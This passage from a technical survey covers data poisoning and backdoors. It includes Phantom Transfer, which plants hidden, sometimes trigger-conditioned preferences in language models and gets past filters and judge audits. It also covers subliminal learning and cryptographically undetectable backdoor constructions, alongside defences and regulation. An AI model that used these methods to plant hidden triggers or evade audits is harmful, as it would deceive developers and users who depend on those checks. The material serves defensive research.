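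The word-count and judge defences flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. The same kinds of filter had caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset. However, the main Phantom Transfer datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so methods such as spectral signatures had no clean majority to compare them with.

The share of poison mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. A reader commenting on a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), suggested a plausible explanation. Clean examples counteract a general shift in opinion, but they do not contain a backdoor's rare trigger, so they teach the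 model nothing about how to behave when the trigger appears. If this is right, adding trusted data protects against attacks that shift opinion but not against backdoors.

Draganov and colleagues also planted a preference for Catholicism that appears mainly when the user mentions Reagan. Half of the training data was clean, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped the attack. The reverse attack, a preference for Reagan triggered by mentions of Catholicism, worked much less well.

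Nobody has identified what transmits the preference, and Draganov and colleagues admit in their follow-up post that "we don't actually know what the poison is". The attack worked better with open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, than with narrower ones, which suggests that the teacher's wording and choice of content play a part. But in another test, the researchers altered the teacher's internal values to produce answers that openly praised the target, and these usually had less effect than the filtered answers.

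### Two different effects

The two studies differ in their conditions:

| | Subliminal learning | Phantom Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | numbers, code, mathematical reasoning | short answers to everyday instructions |
| Teacher and student | same or closely matched starting weights | can come from different families |
| Visible signs of the trait | none found | none found by informed language-model judges |
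| Main doubt | may depend on LoRA and the system prompt in open models | most tests used only poisoned data |

Shah, Chooi and colleagues, in *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, conclude that they are separate phenomena. They repeated both kinds of experiment with 19 animals and gave each training example a score:

average over its tokens of [ log P(token | instruction to love the animal) − log P(token | no instruction) ].

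An example scores high if its wording is more likely when the model is told to love the animal than when it is not. A token with a probability of 0.30 with the instruction and 0.25 without it adds log(0.30/0.25) ≈ 0.18 to the score.

When teacher and student were the same model, training on the 10,000 highest-scoring number lists passed on the preference most strongly, while training on the lowest-scoring lists passed on almost nothing for most animals. When the student was a smaller Qwen model than the teacher, selecting high-scoring examples strengthened the effect only for text. A second score, based on the direction in a model's internal values that corresponds to the trait, also predicted the effect for text but not for numbers. Shah and colleagues infer that people could in principle learn to recognise the signal in text, and that the signal in numbers is harder to detect but rarely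 passes between different models.

The results support the finding that text can pass on a preference after filtering, but they do not repeat the tests of the ten defences. They also suggest that discarding the examples with the highest scores would work better than asking a language model to read each example, though the defender would first have to guess the trait.

Another possible defence against subliminal learning is to ignore, during training, the tokens on which teacher and student make different predictions. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that this removes the effect. Identifying those tokens requires access to the teacher, which a developer may have for its own models but not for text from strangers.

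### Provenance, deduplication and curation

Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where training data and models come from. A *provenance record* for synthetic data could list the model that wrote each example, along with that model's starting weights and instructions. Subliminal learning is a specific reason to keep such records, because the greatest risk comes from a misbehaving model with the same starting weights as the student. A developer could refuse data from such a model even if the data looks harmless. Phantom Transfer works across model families, so a rule based on starting weights does not stop it, but a trustworthy record of the teacher's instructions would expose it. None of these studies measured how well provenance records work in practice, and an anonymous web page has no reliable record to check.

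*Deduplication* removes repeated or nearly identical items, which prevents an attacker from filling the training data with copies of one poisoned page posted on many sites. It would probably have done little against Souly and colleagues' attack, because each poisoned document combined different text with different gibberish.

A more obvious defence against gibberish is to filter out improbable sequences of tokens. Souly and colleagues warn that such filters also flag harmless text, because real data contains a lot of odd text. They also have nothing obvious to flag in Phantom Transfer, where the answers are short, ordinary sentences.

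For images, automatic curation has largely replaced human selection. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes three such systems. LAION keeps pictures that match their captions according to CLIP. DataComp compares selection methods by training the same model on each selection. The system behind Meta's DINOv2 image model starts from trusted pictures, searches 1.2 billion web images for similar ones, and keeps 142 million. These systems can still select poisoned images, because they select for quality or similarity and a poisoned image can have both.

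Gupta and Passerone therefore propose an additional check before training. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, which a simple classifier uses to label the image as clean or poisoned. They tested several classifiers on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack, and a support vector machine did best. The classifier learns from examples of known attacks, so an attack that nobody has yet identified could get through. They plan to add new detectors for new attacks.

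### Audits of the trained model

If filters cannot find the poison, developers can look for its effects in the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on Gemma 3 models:

- Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the suspect model at length and another judges the conversation;
- pre-fill audits, which begin the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let it continue;
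- direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing is.

Petri's ratings hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Pre-fill audits gave mixed results. Direct questions worked best. The judge found something odd in every evaluation of models with an unconditional preference for Reagan, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean model. At these rates, if one model in a hundred were poisoned, only about one in 31 flagged models would actually be poisoned.

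Direct questions and pre-fill audits did much worse when the preference had a trigger, because an auditor who does not know the trigger mostly sees normal behaviour. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing the model's internal values before and after fine-tuning, which might reveal a change even if the auditor never finds the trigger, but they did not test this.

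## How the defences affect one another in one system

Suppose a port authority builds a classifier that sorts camera images into ships, lorries, birds and seven other classes. It collects training images from the web, filters them, trains a network to resist small changes, sets thresholds for its uncertainty scores, and certifies predictions while the system runs. Each defence takes something for granted that an earlier step was supposed to deliver:

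| Step | Defence | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | file hashes, records of origin | the files were clean when someone first recorded them |
| Filtering | outlier scores, reference sets | poison looks unusual, and the reference images are clean |
| Training | adversarial training, added noise | the remaining images and labels show the right classes |
| Calibration | thresholds, conformal label sets | the calibration images are clean and resemble later inputs |
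| Operation | certificates | the network's answer is right, and the certifier is sound (some are not) |

Apart from joint certificates such as FullCert's, which cover changes to the training data and the input together, most guarantees cover a single step.

### Poison that shrinks certified radii

Poisoned data that gets past the filter can weaken the certificates without making any of them false. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) altered training images of one class to reduce smoothed classifiers' certified radii for that class. The labels stayed correct, and no pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image changed by more than 0.03 (about 8 out of 255). The attack repeatedly trains a model on the poisoned data and adjusts the poison to reduce the model's average certified radius on clean images of that class.

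For example, a classifier might separate ships from lorries using a single number. Ships are at 0 and lorries at 4, and a least-squares fit puts the boundary at 2, so a ship has a certified radius of 2. If the attacker moves the training ships to −1, away from the lorries, the boundary moves to 1.5. Real ships are still at 0, so their certified radius falls to 1.5.

The table shows the results for the CIFAR-10 class "ship" with noise of σ = 0.25. SmoothAdv is adversarial training for the smoothed classifier.

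| Training method | Average certified radius, clean → poisoned | Correct with a radius above zero, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 → 0.06 | 85.8% → 26.8% |
| MACER | 0.59 → 0.38 | 83.8% → 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 → 0.27 | 78.8% → 55.8% |

Training with noise stops data poisoning that was not designed to defeat it. An older attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but the accuracy of a network trained with noise fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%.

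The smaller radii reflect a real loss of robustness, since the average change that Mehra and colleagues needed to fool the noise-trained classifier fell from 1.75 to 0.13. A defender with clean labelled images can detect this loss by measuring the radius separately for each class. The overall average is a poor indicator, because if the other nine classes kept a radius of 0.52, the average would fall only to 0.47.

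The poison also affects a system that abstains when it cannot certify a prediction. Suppose the port's system acts only on predictions certified to a radius of 0.25 and sends all other images to human reviewers. With an average radius of 0.059, at most 0.059/0.25 = 24% of ships can have a correct prediction certified to 0.25. The rest go to the reviewers or, worse, are certified as another class. An attacker can therefore overload the reviewers without altering any camera images.

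### Adversarial training can make backdoors easier to plant

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that making a network more robust to adversarial examples makes it more vulnerable to backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises other studies that suggest the same trade-off. The published NeurIPS review of Weng, Lee and Wu's paper (2020) suggested a narrower reading, that robust models rely on different features from ordinary ones and so learn triggers more readily when the poisoned images have correct labels. A change of 8/255 can erase many faint natural features but not a black-and-white checkerboard. If the checkerboard appears only on training images of ships, a robust network is more likely than an ordinary one to use it.

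The effect of adversarial training on a backdoor depends on the training radius and the trigger. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, put a small checkerboard on 0.5% of CIFAR-10's training images and left the labels correct. The backdoor worked more often as the l-infinity radius used in training grew, and at 12/255 it succeeded every time. At 16/255 it almost never worked, but clean accuracy was down to about 70%. Training on images with slightly displaced pixels gave 3% attack success and 84% clean accuracy, probably because the displacement distorts the checkerboard. This method did not work well against a faint picture blended over the whole image. For that trigger, ordinary adversarial training at 4/255 cut the success rate from 98% to 5%.

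A defender does not know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. Another method, which repairs the trained network with clean data, had a higher attack success rate (7.8%) but also higher clean accuracy (88.2%). On CIFAR-100, the combined training reduced clean accuracy by about 20 points. It used an l-infinity radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, so it probably protects less against adversarial examples than training at the usual radius.

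One attack can also make another easier or harder. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites evidence that poisoning makes it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data, and that a backdoor can make a model harder to copy.

### Why success rates cannot be multiplied

If a filter, a detector and an abstention rule each stop 90% of attacks, anywhere from 0% to 10% of attacks could get past all three, depending on how much their failures overlap. The figure is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if they fail independently. It can be much higher if they all use features from the same network, because an attack that fools one will then often fool the others.

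If 50 of 1,000 known attacks pass all three layers, one picked at random succeeds 5% of the time, fifty times the 0.1% expected from multiplying the layers' individual pass rates. An attacker who can run copies of the layers can try all 1,000 in advance and use only the 50 that work, so the success rate is 100%. Independence between the layers would not help much against this attacker, who needs only one working attack and could still expect to find one among the 1,000.

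Combined layers can also work better than they would if they were independent, because one attack has to satisfy several conditions at once. If USAD's two tests had worked independently, together they would have caught about 50% of adaptively attacked batches of ten, but the combined test caught 81.8%. The combined system therefore needs its own evaluation against adaptive attacks.

Proven limits on the probability of failure are easier to combine because they can be added, as in dual smoothing, even if the failures are related. With three limits of 1%, the probability of at least one failure is at most 3%, provided that the assumptions behind all three hold at the same time.

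### What a dishonest trainer can hide

The port authority may pay a company to train the network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a company can keep secret control over the model. The paper's first construction uses *digital signatures*. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key.

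The trainer adds a signature check to a normal classifier. The check treats the last bits of some pixel values as a possible signature of the rest of the image. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the trainer's chosen answer instead of its normal one. For a common signature length of 512 bits, signing an ImageNet-sized photograph changes at most 512 of its 150,528 values, each by one step out of 255, so the l2 length of the change is at most √512/255 = 0.089.

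The only assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, a buyer who can only send inputs and see outputs cannot find a single image on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Having the weights would not help the buyer find one either, but it might reveal the signature check.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which computes

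h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

where the gᵢ are random vectors and training sets only the wᵢ. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the buyer's data and tampers only with the random draws. It chooses the gᵢ so that, for a secret vector k, every product gᵢ·k is close to 0.5, 1.5 or another half-integer. Adding k to an image then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign, so a score of 0.7 becomes about −0.7 and the predicted class flips.

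Telling these vectors from honestly generated ones would mean solving continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as the lattice problems behind encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Filters such as spectral signatures therefore cannot find the backdoor unless they also break that encryption. However, anyone who sees the same image with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to obtain k.

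### Why this limits a buyer's robustness checks

A model may pass a buyer's attack tests without being robust. If the trainer adds the signature backdoor to a classifier that has no adversarial examples, every image then has one, but no efficient attack can find it without the key.

The proof also implies that an efficient, sound certifier can certify almost none of the predictions of honestly trained networks at a radius larger than the backdoor's change. It cannot certify a backdoored network's predictions at that radius, because every input to that network has an adversarial example within it. If it could certify many of the honest networks' predictions, it would distinguish the two kinds of network, which the proof rules out.

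This does not invalidate a certificate that a buyer has obtained. In a network with limited sensitivity, the buyer can compute the bound from the delivered weights, so the trainer cannot hide a trigger smaller than the certified radius. The trainer could still hide a larger trigger, such as a sticker.

Further training by the buyer may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can convert any network into a slightly larger one that computes the same function and does not change under gradient descent. The buyer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. Producing this proof takes far more computation than training, and it does not help a buyer who relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm.

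Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a gap in the cosine construction: people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. They also strengthen the earlier results with a backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The trainer draws this layer so that it maps a secret vector z almost to zero, which makes the outputs for x and x + z nearly equal for every input x. If the layer compresses the input strongly, even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish it from an honest one. Because this backdoor makes different inputs produce nearly equal outputs, a certificate that the prediction is stable offers no protection against it.

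*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attack hides a sparse signal under random noise in the weights of the last layers. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three detectors did little better than guessing. However, the proof of undetectability compares the backdoored network with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original. The attack also lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and a buyer who knew the original's accuracy might notice the drop.

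An attacker who can only poison the data has less power than one who controls the training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that if training can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a rule based on one secret position was easy to plant and recover, while a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem was neither. The paper's theorem does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised for the trigger rule. The defender also has to obtain examples with the trigger first, which may be the hardest part.

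### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a buyer could smooth the delivered model with noise much larger than the trigger. For example, noise with σ = 0.25 on each pixel would overwhelm a signature hidden in the pixels' last bits. But a trainer who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger or one that survives the noise.

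Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a trainer can corrupt a model's answers in a whole neighbourhood around a chosen input. The model then assigns the wrong class to nearly all the noisy copies of that input, and smoothing certifies that class. Their defence therefore queries the model at random points across the whole range of inputs, where a model that is accurate on average is usually right.

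For example, suppose the correct answer is 2x + 1, and the trainer has made the model return 100 at x = 3. The defender queries x = 5 and x = 7, gets 11 and 15, and extends the line back to x = 3, which gives the correct answer, 7. When there are many input variables, the method queries two random points on a line through the input being checked. It repeats this several times and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers do no harm. The number of queries does not grow with the number of variables, and the defender needs no labelled data.

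The guarantee requires no security assumption about the trainer, but the correct answers must be close to a linear function, and the defender must know how the inputs are distributed. Errors also grow with the number of inputs n. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic method requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) at most points, or δ/2,000 for 100 inputs. Similar methods exist for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees, but no such simple rule is known for recognising ships in photographs.

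### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues conclude that three kinds of defence against adversarial examples have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. They note that all three involve a trade-off with accuracy and require extra computation. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and does not require anyone to certify predictions.

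Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

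Article 15 does not require a robustness certificate or set a radius. The Act requires providers to have high-risk systems assessed for conformity, and some of these assessments end in a certificate. This kind of certificate records compliance with the Act's rules and proves nothing about individual predictions.
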